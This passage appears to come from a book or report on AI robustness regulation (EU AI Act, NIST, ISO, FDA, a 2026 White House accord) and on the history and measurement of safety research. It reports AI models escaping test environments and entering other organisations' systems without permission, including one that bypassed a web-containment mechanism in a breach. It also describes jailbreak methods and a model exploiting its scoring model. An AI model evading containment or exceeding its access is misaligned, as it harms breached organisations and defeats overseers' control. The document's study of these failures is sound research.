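Companies adopted most of the safeguards described so far voluntarily and could drop them. A standard, a contract or a law can make these safeguards mandatory.

A property usually becomes a requirement in steps. Engineers agree on what the property means, and someone designs a test for it. A standards body writes both into a document that any company can follow. Then a customer puts the document into a contract, an auditor checks against it, or a legislature passes a law that refers to it. Car brakes have been through all of these steps, and American rules require an ordinary car travelling at 100 km/h to be able to stop within 70 metres.

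Mądry and colleagues published a definition of adversarial robustness in 2017, and RobustBench later provided a test for it. European legislators wrote robustness into law even though that test uses small photographs that have little to do with most commercial products and no regulator has set a passing score.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. These include standalone software, such as programs that rank job applicants or mark exams, and systems built into products that already have safety rules, such as lifts. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.

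On robustness, the article requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its environment. It suggests backups and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after its release, the developer must also deal with feedback loops, in which the system's biased outputs become its later inputs. An example is the hospital warning that looks like a false alarm because a doctor acted on it.

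The statute's cybersecurity requirements cover adversarial examples, which were known mainly to machine-learning researchers ten years earlier. It defines them as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Developers must take measures "where appropriate" against these inputs, poisoned training data and theft of confidential information.

Distribution shift fits the wording less well, because nothing in the model or its surroundings was faulty when the hospital took over a geriatric clinic. The duty to perform consistently fits better, but the article doesn't specify how far accuracy may fall. It requires the developer to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions. The developer of the infection model could have declared 92.5%, which was true for the old mix of patients, and the hospital would still have got 80% after taking over the clinic. Article 13 of the Act also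 requires the instructions to describe known circumstances that could affect the declared figure. That would have helped the hospital if the developer had tested older patients separately.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical threshold for accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. It leaves measurement to later work and requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act doesn't clearly define these terms. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) found legal shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, requires developers of these models to carry out and document adversarial testing, but it also sets no pass mark.

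Developers of most stand-alone systems can assess their own compliance. *Article 15*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a checklist with a yes-or-no question on whether the developer has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. A developer could truthfully answer yes even if the model did badly on those tests. The checklist is one institute's reading of the law, but it shows how easily a robustness requirement can become a requirement to document tests. Kroll and colleagues warned about this kind of symbolic compliance.

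### A duty that is waiting for its standard

Article 15 does not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* amended the Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The original date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026, so their developers gained 16 months.

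Part of the reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, legislators wanted companies to have standards and guidelines before the duties began. Once the EU has published a standard in its official journal, a system that meets it benefits from a "presumption of conformity" (Data Protection Report, 2026), so its developer can point to a specific list of tests instead of arguing about what "appropriate" means.

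In the EU, the obligation came before the standard, and how demanding the obligation is will probably depend on the standard. If the standard requires attacks tailored to each system, companies will have to hire people who can carry them out. They would have to change much less if it required only a documented test plan.

### NIST and the reliability of agents

The United States has relied more on voluntary documents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework defines robustness as a system's ability "to maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", a definition taken from an international vocabulary.

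An organisation that follows the framework documents how far a system's results hold beyond the conditions it was developed in. It also monitors the system in production and shows that the system can fail safely, particularly outside the limits of its knowledge. Amodei and colleagues asked for almost the same thing in 2016.

NIST doesn't certify anyone under its AI Risk Management Framework, and it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. The framework can still have legal effect when a law refers to it. For example, a Texas law that took effect in January 2026 offers a defence to companies that substantially follow the framework's generative AI version and discover a violation through their own internal review.

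NIST has since turned to agents. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure them, including against the risk that a model might do damage even when nobody has attacked it. Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and three colleagues focused on that risk in Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). One of their examples is an airline agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts. They thought NIST's existing frameworks didn't fully cover such failures.

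They recommended that testers:

- run every task several times (the team used five runs);
- reword the instructions, change the format of the data and make some of the agent's tools fail;
- compare the agent's stated confidence with its results;
- record how often the agent breaks an explicit rule, and how much harm this does.

The team also wanted companies to set thresholds that an agent must reach before it moves from a sandbox to real work. The threshold could be low for a coding assistant whose suggestions a person reviews, but an agent that acts alone in critical infrastructure would probably need to succeed 99.9% to 99.999% of the time. In March 2026 the team wrote that no agent was close to that success rate.

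Checking such thresholds takes many test runs. At 1,000 tasks a day, a 99.9% reliable agent fails about once a day, and a 99.999% reliable one about once in 100 days. To be 95% confident that an agent is at least 99.9% reliable, a tester would need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. For 99.999%, the tester would need about 300,000. Five runs per task can reveal that an agent is inconsistent, but they are far too few to certify a very reliable one. A regulator who wanted a numerical threshold like the one for brakes would also have to decide who pays for the testing.

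### Machines and cars

Older engineering standards do set numerical targets. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts these systems into four levels according to how much risk they have to reduce. At the third level, a system that works continuously must have less than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. But this figure applies to random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay. For design mistakes, including those in software, the standard prescribes working methods instead. The numbers do not carry over easily to neural networks, as Khlaaf's criticism of borrowed hardware techniques would suggest.

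ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is an attempt to connect AI with this tradition. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first. The second doesn't fully fit those standards, but engineers can find other methods to make up the difference. Nobody knows suitable methods for the third. The report also discusses drift, adversarial inputs, reward hacking and safe exploration, which brings much of the 2016 list into a document for safety engineers. As a technical report, however, it gives guidance and sets no requirements, so companies can't be certified against it.

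ISO/PAS 8800, published at the end of 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and is closer to a working procedure. The developer starts with a requirement for the whole car, such as stopping in time for a pedestrian, and works out from it what the AI component must do, what its training data must contain, and what tests would provide enough evidence. They then write a safety argument connecting the evidence to the original requirement, and keep collecting evidence after release.

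ISO/PAS 8800 builds on two earlier car standards, one for parts that malfunction and one for cars that are unsafe even though every part works as designed, the same kind of problem the Mars Polar Lander had. The acceptable error rate depends on the hazard, since missing a pedestrian is worse than misreading a parking sign, so the specification doesn't set one robustness score for all cars. ISO can't enforce the specification, so it becomes an obligation only when someone else requires it, such as a carmaker in a supplier's contract.

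### Planned changes to medical devices

Regulation can also make distribution shift worse. In the United States, medical device manufacturers generally need new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule makes sense for a pacemaker, but it discourages manufacturers from retraining a diagnostic model when the patient population changes.

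In December 2022 Congress gave manufacturers another option, a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices two years later. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test each one, and the risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without seeking authorisation again.

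Suppose the infection model is such a device. The plan might allow retraining every three months on data from recent patients. The manufacturer could replace the old version only if the new one made no more mistakes on fresh test data, both among younger patients and among older ones. A version that diagnosed a different disease would fall outside the plan and need a new submission.

Each manufacturer proposes accuracy criteria for its device, the FDA reviews them, and the manufacturer must then keep to them. This comes closest to the brake rule, except that each device has its own figure instead of one the FDA sets for all. It works because the manufacturer can get labelled data and measure the property that matters. The manufacturer would find it much harder to propose a credible figure for robustness to attacks nobody has invented yet.

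### The White House accord

The newest commitments cover frontier models. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls at each company, an internal team that checks that the controls work, an outside auditor that checks them again, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

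The accord uses the word "robust" to describe the companies' controls and processes. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), webindia123's detailed account, includes no requirement that the models themselves be robust to attack or to unfamiliar inputs. The controls have to monitor capabilities and alignment, particularly around cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models don't hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways".

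This last requirement, a form of containment, is the closest to safe exploration. Mascellino connects it to incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their intended environments.

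The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
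| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The companies are thus due to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards, which they write themselves, have to exist. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no means of enforcement. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law later may make sense.

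The accord resembles the other texts in leaving the pass mark to someone else:

| Text | Legal force | How a company shows compliance | Who sets the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, applies from December 2027 | Documentation and an assessment, often its own | Nobody yet |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | Its own records | The organisation |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | None | No certification | Nobody |
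| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | A safety argument backed by tests | The developer |
| FDA change plans | Optional, binding once authorised | Tests of each new version | The manufacturer, after FDA review |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Reports from an outside auditor to a board committee | The company |

### Does the law have to wait for research?

Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, argued in a 2020 essay that technical work can help bring about such rules. He called social and political pressure on AI companies "governance demand", to distinguish it from what consumers want. A legislature or professional body will usually demand only what looks achievable. If the necessary techniques are ten years away, a large company can say the demand is impossible to meet. That claim is harder to defend if the techniques are a year away, and harder still if someone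 has published them.

A company that meets a demand therefore makes it more legitimate, perhaps by contradicting competitors who say it can't be met. Critch concluded that researchers should anticipate what society will want from AI over the next 10 to 30 years and start publishing solutions, without exaggerating how complete they are. He thought this was the main way present-day technical research could reduce the risk of human extinction. His main examples were fairness and interpretability rather than robustness, which he expected companies to work on anyway.

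In the comments, a reader who had worked for a medical equipment company liked the principle but disagreed with the conclusion drawn from it. Manufacturers already had to document every step of development and quality assurance, including for diagnostic devices that contained AI. The regulator could audit the documents and keep a product off the market if the process wasn't good enough. The reader thought governments could impose the same duties on companies that develop other powerful AI systems without any new inventions, and did not think a lack of technical progress was holding back oversight.

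Later rules about process have required things that already existed. The White House accord, for example, calls for teams, auditors and committees, all of which existed in 2020. But the EU also made resistance to adversarial examples a legal duty, although researchers had not achieved it even for small photographs.

But it did affect what the law could require, and Critch has a point there. If Article 15 had required every image classifier to be right 95% of the time under attack, nobody could have complied, and companies would have had good reason to call the requirement unreasonable. The legislators instead wrote "as resilient as possible" and "where appropriate". The 16-month delay also partly fits the argument, but a standards committee can be late even when the techniques exist.

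Regulators can require documentation and audits first, but to require a particular result, they need a way to measure it and some evidence that a company can achieve it. Work like Anthropic's classifiers provides both. A developer who claims that nobody could filter dangerous requests at a reasonable cost now has to explain how a competitor does it for a small fraction of its computing bill.

### New demand or existing practice

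The White House accord mostly describes what companies were already doing. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies had already adopted several of its practices, and that leading laboratories already had guardrails of the kind it describes. Those guardrails had not always worked. A month earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that the model behind a breach of the AI company Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web. Outside audits could help if the auditors try to defeat the controls instead of confirming that they exist.

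By contrast, manufacturers already wanted to update their models when the FDA introduced its plans, and engineers already knew how to retrain and compare versions. The plans removed an obstacle to updating, and in return manufacturers committed to their tests beforehand.

Legal cases have created some demand for robustness even without a standard for it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer about fares. Duball reports that OpenAI now faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach, and that the plaintiffs argue the model's autonomy is no defence. A company that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to prevent them.

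Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the most likely to create new demand for robustness. Few of the organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed in 2020 secured their machine-learning systems, and the Act will require this for every high-risk system it covers. Developers of chatbots already have commercial reasons to test them against attacks. The law may matter more for a program that ranks job applicants, because the employer chooses and pays for it, while the applicants have no say and are harmed most by its mistakes.

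## What safety researchers added to existing work

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes the history of AI safety as speculation that gradually became science. It starts with the mathematician I. J. Good, who imagined machines that design ever better machines, continues with the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, and places the growth of experimental work after Bostrom's 2014 book. That order makes sense for the paper's subject, the risk of human extinction. By contrast, in adversarial robustness, distribution shift and safe exploration, safety researchers added to existing work rather than finding the problems before engineers took them over.

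In 2016 Amodei and colleagues wrote that there was a "sizable body of prior work" on distribution shift and safe exploration, and called safe exploration "arguably the most studied" of their five problems. They found less earlier work on side effects and reward hacking. So the problems on their list that fit most easily into reliability engineering were also ones that other researchers had already studied.

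Safety researchers could still have contributed by inventing methods, renaming problems, speeding up work or bringing in people. Each claim needs different evidence.

| Contribution | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| Inventing a method | A method with no close predecessor, which safety researchers published first and engineers then used |
| Renaming a problem | The same methods and much the same researchers, with a new description |
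| Speeding up work | Faster growth than in comparable subjects, starting after something safety researchers did |
| Bringing in people | Researchers or engineers who changed subject because of safety arguments, money or jobs |

### Inventing methods

Control engineers were designing for the worst case decades before anyone attacked an image classifier. George Zames's 1981 paper founded H-infinity control, which limits the effect of the most harmful disturbance of a given size. The min-max formula for adversarial training has the same form. Mądry and colleagues traced their formula to the statistician Abraham Wald's work on such problems in the 1930s and 1940s.

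Research on distribution shift is similarly old. Jeffrey Schlimmer and Richard Granger described concept drift in 1986, and Hidetoshi Shimodaira published the standard analysis of importance weights under covariate shift in 2000. For safe exploration, Eitan Altman published a textbook on constrained Markov decision processes in 1999. Safe exploration already had two thorough reviews by 2016, so Amodei and colleagues described only its general directions.

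Spammers tried to evade filters from the beginning. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues analysed spam filtering as a game in which the spammer looks for the easiest change that will get a message past the filter. At the end of 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples for deep networks in "Intriguing properties of neural networks". Tiny changes to images of a school bus and a white dog made a classifier label both as ostriches. Ian Goodfellow worked on that paper and, more than three years later, on the OpenAI post that called such examples a concrete problem in AI safety.

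Even the call to make safety a technical subject had a precedent. Amodei and colleagues mention a paper from more than 20 years earlier that urged researchers to formalise Isaac Asimov's rule that robots must not harm humans. One of its two authors was Oren Etzioni, the sceptic who, as Amodei later recalled, approved of the 2016 list.

Safety researchers pointed out gaps between the old methods and the new systems, though they did not discover these problems or invent most of the basic methods. For example, Amodei and colleagues noted that nobody had yet tested the existing risk-sensitive methods with deep neural networks. They also knew of no work that combined detecting unfamiliar inputs with falling back on a cautious policy.

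Some methods came from safety work. Anthropic's classifiers are the clearest case, because a team working under a safety policy designed them and the company uses them in a product. Separate filters for checking messages already existed, but training one from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects was new.

### What a search for "robust" finds

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) wrote *AI Safety for Everyone* to challenge the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. In November 2023 they searched two databases for papers that contained a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as design or deployment. They found 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (a method called snowball sampling). After reading titles,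 abstracts and then full texts, they kept 383, about one in seven.

They sorted these papers by the risk each one addressed. From most to least common, the eight types were:

1. noise and outliers
2. lack of monitoring
3. system misspecification
4. lack of control enforcement, such as goals that don't match human preferences
5. unsafe exploration
6. adversarial attacks
7. distributions that change over time
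8. undesirable behaviour, including theoretical work on superintelligence

The number of papers had grown since 2016, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh assumed this was partly because deep learning had spread. They concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering, and compared one large group of papers on accurate and robust classification to reliability engineering.

Their choice of search terms helps explain this result. Statisticians have long used "robust" for methods that work despite bad data, so a paper on a classifier that handles mislabelled examples will match "robust\*" whether or not its authors have heard of AI safety. Noise and outliers would probably have been a smaller category if the search had used only "safe\*" and "align\*". A paper that discussed concept drift without using any of the three words would not have matched.

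Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh tried to correct for this by excluding papers whose stated motivation didn't include a clear need for safe AI. But a researcher can write that unreliable classifiers are dangerous without having taken the problem from safety research. Their review also leaves out online forums and most papers without peer review, where much of the work on extreme risks appears. It is good evidence that much published safety research is ordinary engineering, but it can't show who influenced whom.

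Other studies also show how little these words reveal about a paper's subject. Probasco, Toney and Curlee (2023), in *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, searched 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 terms such as "safety", "privacy" and "fairness". About 14% of the papers used at least one, most often "reliability" or "robustness". Many researchers used "robustness" as a routine measure for comparing methods. Among the 50 most-cited papers from 2021 that mentioned reliability, roughly a third were about using AI to make something else reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine.

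### Three counts of the same field

In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) looked for groups of papers that cite one another. They searched for "safe exploration" and "adversarial example" but left out "distributional shift" because researchers use the term in so many areas of machine learning. Their decision is evidence that distribution shift was never mainly a safety research topic.

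CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) defines safety research much more widely in *How we define AI safety tools*, as work to ensure that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. This is close to a definition of reliability engineering, and it explicitly covers adversarial inputs, distribution shift and noisy data. ETO ordinarily excludes research agendas, so "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" might not count. ETO reports the resulting totals in *Still a drop in the bucket*.

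*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) defines "AI safety" more narrowly, as work on frontier systems and misalignment, and puts reliability in a separate class. It used a language model to read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences.

| Study | What counts as safety | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | Groups of papers on robustness, interpretability or learning goals from people | 15,197 | Under 1% of AI research |
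| ETO | Making AI systems work as intended in real use | About 45,000 (2018–2023) | About 2% of AI research |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Frontier AI and misalignment | 2,328 (2019–2026) | 4.2% of papers at three conferences |

The choice of definition matters most for adversarial robustness. Toner and Acharya found 4,406 papers in a single group that was almost entirely about adversarial examples. The conference study found only 26 safety papers of any kind in 2020, so it must have classified most work on adversarial images as something else. By choosing the wide or the narrow definition, someone could argue either that safety researchers built this field or that they had little to do with it.

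ETO's *AI safety* uses the wide definition and counts articles from 2019 to 2024. Eight of the ten largest producers are universities or research institutes, and the other two are Google and Microsoft. Companies with fewer articles include IBM (241) and the car parts maker Bosch (93).

### Renaming problems

There is good evidence that safety researchers renamed existing work, especially in adversarial robustness. Researchers were already studying adversarial examples when OpenAI presented them as safety work in 2017, and they kept using much the same methods afterwards.

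The papers' vocabulary changed too. Toney and Probasco (2023), in *Who Cares About Trust?*, tracked one large group of papers on adversarial attacks that grew quickly from about 2017. Over that period, the share of papers with at least one of the 13 trustworthiness terms in the title or abstract rose from 25% to 57%. The most common term was "robustness". Some of these researchers may also have changed their subject, but their papers still cited one another enough to stay in the same group.

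Toner and Acharya found "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in a group of papers about the future of AI, where it was the second most-cited work, after Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Its closest connections were apparently with books on superintelligence, not papers on adversarial examples. Each paper can belong to only one group, so robustness researchers may still have cited it, as Hendrycks and Gimpel did.

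The broader meaning of "AI safety" may also explain part of the rise in support for it among researchers. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% of machine-learning researchers in a survey wanted the field to give AI safety more priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016. The report warns that the two surveys defined safety differently. The newer one described it as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at following their operators' intentions, which a researcher could want without worrying about superintelligence.

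### Benchmarks and the pace of research

The best-documented way safety researchers sped up research was by building benchmarks. Amodei and colleagues had suggested building toy environments in which careless agents would come to harm but clever ones could learn to predict the danger. DeepMind's grid worlds fit this description, as does Safety Gym, which Amodei helped build.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested building a speech recogniser that detects when it is uncertain. A few months later, Hendrycks and Gimpel cited the paper and included speech recognition in their tests of error and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. They listed the choice of standard tasks and measures among their main contributions, and hoped other researchers would beat their simple detector. Many tried, as the range of methods in the OpenOOD benchmark shows.

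These benchmarks were influential among researchers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used citation counts to pick two representative papers for each type of risk. For noise and outliers, they chose Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper and a benchmark of corrupted images that Hendrycks helped create. For unsafe exploration, one of the two was the Safety Gym paper.

It is harder to show that the benchmarks made the whole field grow faster. Toner and Acharya found almost no papers in their robustness groups before 2014, slow growth from about 2015 and very fast growth from about 2017. The timing fits the 2016 list and OpenAI's post, but also the discovery of adversarial examples and the boom in deep learning. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how models work, grew rapidly over the same years, and Toner and Acharya thought European privacy law might have encouraged that growth.

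ETO's totals also leave it unclear whether the organisations that promoted AI safety caused the growth in safety research. The yearly number of safety articles grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023. AI research as a whole grew more slowly but still more than doubled between 2017 and 2022, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. Between 2019 and 2024, safety output grew by 66% in the United States, 119% in Britain, 365% in China and 1,481% in India. If those organisations had caused most of the extra growth, we might expect it to be fastest in the United States and Britain, where many of them were. Output can grow faster in countries that start with fewer papers, though, so this comparison is only suggestive.

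Faster work may also have gone in the wrong direction. Toner and Acharya wondered whether the prestige of adversarial examples had led researchers to neglect related problems. Gilmer and colleagues had already complained in 2018 about the number of papers on imperceptible changes to inputs.

### Grants for adversarial robustness

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, paid for research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". The largest of these grants was $1,430,000 over three years to MIT for Mądry's work. Another was $330,000 to Berkeley for work by David Wagner, who had helped break many of the early defences.

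Other grants went to researchers at the start of their careers. Open Philanthropy gave Stanford $330,792 for Dimitris Tsipras, one of Mądry's co-authors on adversarial training. It also gave $265,000 for Cihang Xie's work at Santa Cruz, and later another $114,000 to cover the costs of two graduate students. Good Ventures lists a $320,000 grant to the University of Southern California for Robin Jia's work on adversarial robustness and distribution shift. Open Philanthropy gave Carnegie Mellon $343,235 for work by Aditi Raghunathan, whom it had already supported in 2021.

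These seven grants add up to about $3.1 million. They paid for research, but they can't have started the boom in adversarial robustness. At least four date from 2021 or later, several years after the boom began, and Mądry and Wagner were already among the best-known researchers in the field. To show that the money sped up their work, one would need to know what they would have done without it, perhaps by comparing them with similar applicants who were turned down.

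The grants do have a personal connection to the 2016 list through Daniel Dewey and Nick Beckstead, whom Amodei and colleagues had thanked for helpful discussions. Dewey later helped investigate the grants to MIT and Berkeley for Open Philanthropy, and Beckstead helped investigate the first grant to Santa Cruz. The list also had some support from a safety funder, since a Future of Life Institute grant supported one of its authors, Paul Christiano.

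### Bringing in people

Dan Hendrycks wanted a research agenda to attract new people to the field as well as list unsolved problems. He explained the strategy behind his 2021 roadmap in issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI alignment research. He thought the field needed thousands of researchers and wanted more than a third of the machine-learning community to work on safety. A philosophical argument about superintelligence would not persuade most of them to join, so he planned to attract them with interesting problems and reward safety work with prestige.

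Hendrycks and his co-authors avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and only hinted at human extinction, or wrote "permanent catastrophe" instead. Hendrycks argued that people who learned to prevent familiar risks would be easier to persuade about unfamiliar ones, and that a larger research community could make safety methods cheaper through many small improvements. He criticised alignment researchers who looked down on people working on problems with near-term uses, such as adversarial examples.

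He still had a long-term reason to care about adversarial robustness. Suppose a powerful AI system tries to maximise the score that another model gives its work. If the scoring model has weaknesses, the system may exploit them, as an attacker would, and get a high score for bad work. The scoring model therefore has to be robust against a very capable optimiser. A recruit who spends years on slightly altered photographs may develop useful skills for this problem but never work on it.

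The number of people working on safety has grown. In the conference study, safety papers rose from 9 in 2019, or 0.3% of all accepted papers, to 999 in 2026, or 8.3%. Most of the growth came from people without a connection to a known safety organisation or funder. Researchers with such a connection produced five of the nine papers in 2019 and 150 of the 954 that the study could check in 2026, so their share fell from more than half to about a sixth.

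Hendrycks had hoped that more researchers would work on safety, but it isn't clear that his strategy brought them in. The newcomers may have been responding to chatbots more than to anyone's recruiting. The share of safety papers rose only from 0.7% to 1.5% in the two years after his roadmap, then jumped to 4.2% in 2024, when researchers had had time to study ChatGPT and its competitors. Adversarial robustness was the largest area of safety research from 2020 to 2022, but interpretability overtook it in 2023.

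Some of the safety papers acknowledge direct support, with Open Philanthropy named in 120, the Long-Term Future Fund in ten and the Future of Life Institute in eight. That is about 5% of the total, and probably an underestimate, because the study could miss acknowledgements near the end of a paper.

A few people can also connect fields that otherwise have little contact. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within either AI safety or AI ethics. 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. The division is less complete than these figures suggest, since about half of the researchers with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. Roytburg and Miller did not study links between safety researchers and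 reliability engineers, but a few people could be just as important there.

Such links can form through people's careers. Amodei went from speech recognition to safety research and then to running Anthropic. Catherine Olsson, who investigated at least four of the robustness grants, later joined Anthropic, as did Wagner's collaborator Nicholas Carlini. Mądry went to OpenAI in 2023 to lead its team on catastrophic risks, and the company moved him to work on reasoning the following year.

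These moves brought knowledge of attacks and defences to companies that now need it. There is much less evidence about the engineers who monitor hospital models or run data-centre cooling. Their methods mostly come from older work in statistics and control engineering, and the engineers could have learned them without meeting a safety researcher.

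## Whether robustness and reliability rise with capability

If more capable models were automatically more robust, companies competing on capability would also produce robustness. Researchers have compared dozens of models to see how far robustness rises with capability. The results differ depending on whether a model has to answer a hard question, resist a jailbreak, or, as an agent, get a task right every time.

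### One score for capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything that ordinary capability benchmarks don't. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. They worked in four steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense. This gave a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
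2. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not outweigh the rest.
3. They found the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out as much as possible, which statisticians call the first principal component. A model's weighted sum is its capability score.
4. They ranked the models by capability score and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

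Models that do well on one capability benchmark usually do well on the others, so the weighted sum works much like an overall grade. The sum accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest models in the comparison, scored 4.85, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, the correlation is

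*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Suppose two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the top two. Those two models' ranks each differ by 1 and the rest by 0, so *ρ* = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, or 90%. Identical rankings give 100%, reversed rankings give −100%, and unrelated rankings give about zero.

Ren and colleagues called this figure the capabilities correlation. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, so a high correlation means that more capable models tended to score as safer. They treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

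### Hard questions and hostile prompts

Eight of the tests concerned adversarial robustness. For the two tests of image classifiers, the team used ordinary accuracy on ImageNet as the capability score.

| Test | Where the inputs came from | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | People wrote questions that fooled older language models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Researchers added typos, swapped words and rephrased sentences | 65.5% |
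| AdvGLUE++ | Researchers swapped words, with stronger attacks on newer models | 45.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | People wrote 1,405 jailbreak templates | −31.4% |
| TAP | A language model wrote jailbreaks and refined them | −42.8% |
| GCG | An algorithm used gradients to find text to add to a prompt | −28.4% |
| ImageNet-A | Researchers collected unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard | 97.9% |
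| PGD on ImageNet | An algorithm changed each pixel by up to 8 out of 255 | −41.8% |

ANLI and ImageNet-A behave like capability benchmarks. Both contain examples chosen because models at the time got them wrong, and later models get many of them right because they are better at the underlying task. AdvGLUE alters sentences to attack models, but the attacks made little difference to how the models ranked. The capabilities correlation was 65.5% on the altered sentences and 61.7% on the ordinary versions of the same tasks.

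More capable models resisted jailbreaks slightly less often. Ren and colleagues suggested that static benchmarks follow capability more closely than dynamic attacks do. This can't be the whole explanation, because their jailbreaks were transfer attacks, developed on other models and not adapted to the model under test.

The model's task probably matters more. ANLI requires the model to find the right answer, which takes capability, whereas resisting a jailbreak requires it to decline a request it may be able to carry out. A weak model may pass some jailbreak tests because it doesn't understand the prompt, or because its answer is too poor to count as harmful.

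More capable models also knew more that is useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. On a test of this knowledge, where knowing more counts as less safe, the correlations between capability and safety score were between −81% and −88%.

### Two ways to measure calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right. Amodei and colleagues wanted models to have an internal sign of failure, which calibrated confidence would provide.

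Whether calibration improves with capability depends on the formula. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's stated probability and what happened, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. If *c* is the model's confidence and *a*(*c*) is the share of answers it gets right at that confidence, the score splits into two parts:

Brier score = E[(*a*(*c*) − *c*)²] + E[*a*(*c*) × (1 − *a*(*c*))]

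The first part is calibration error, and its square root is the RMS (root mean squared) calibration error. The second part, refinement, shrinks as the model's accuracy approaches 100% and doesn't measure whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

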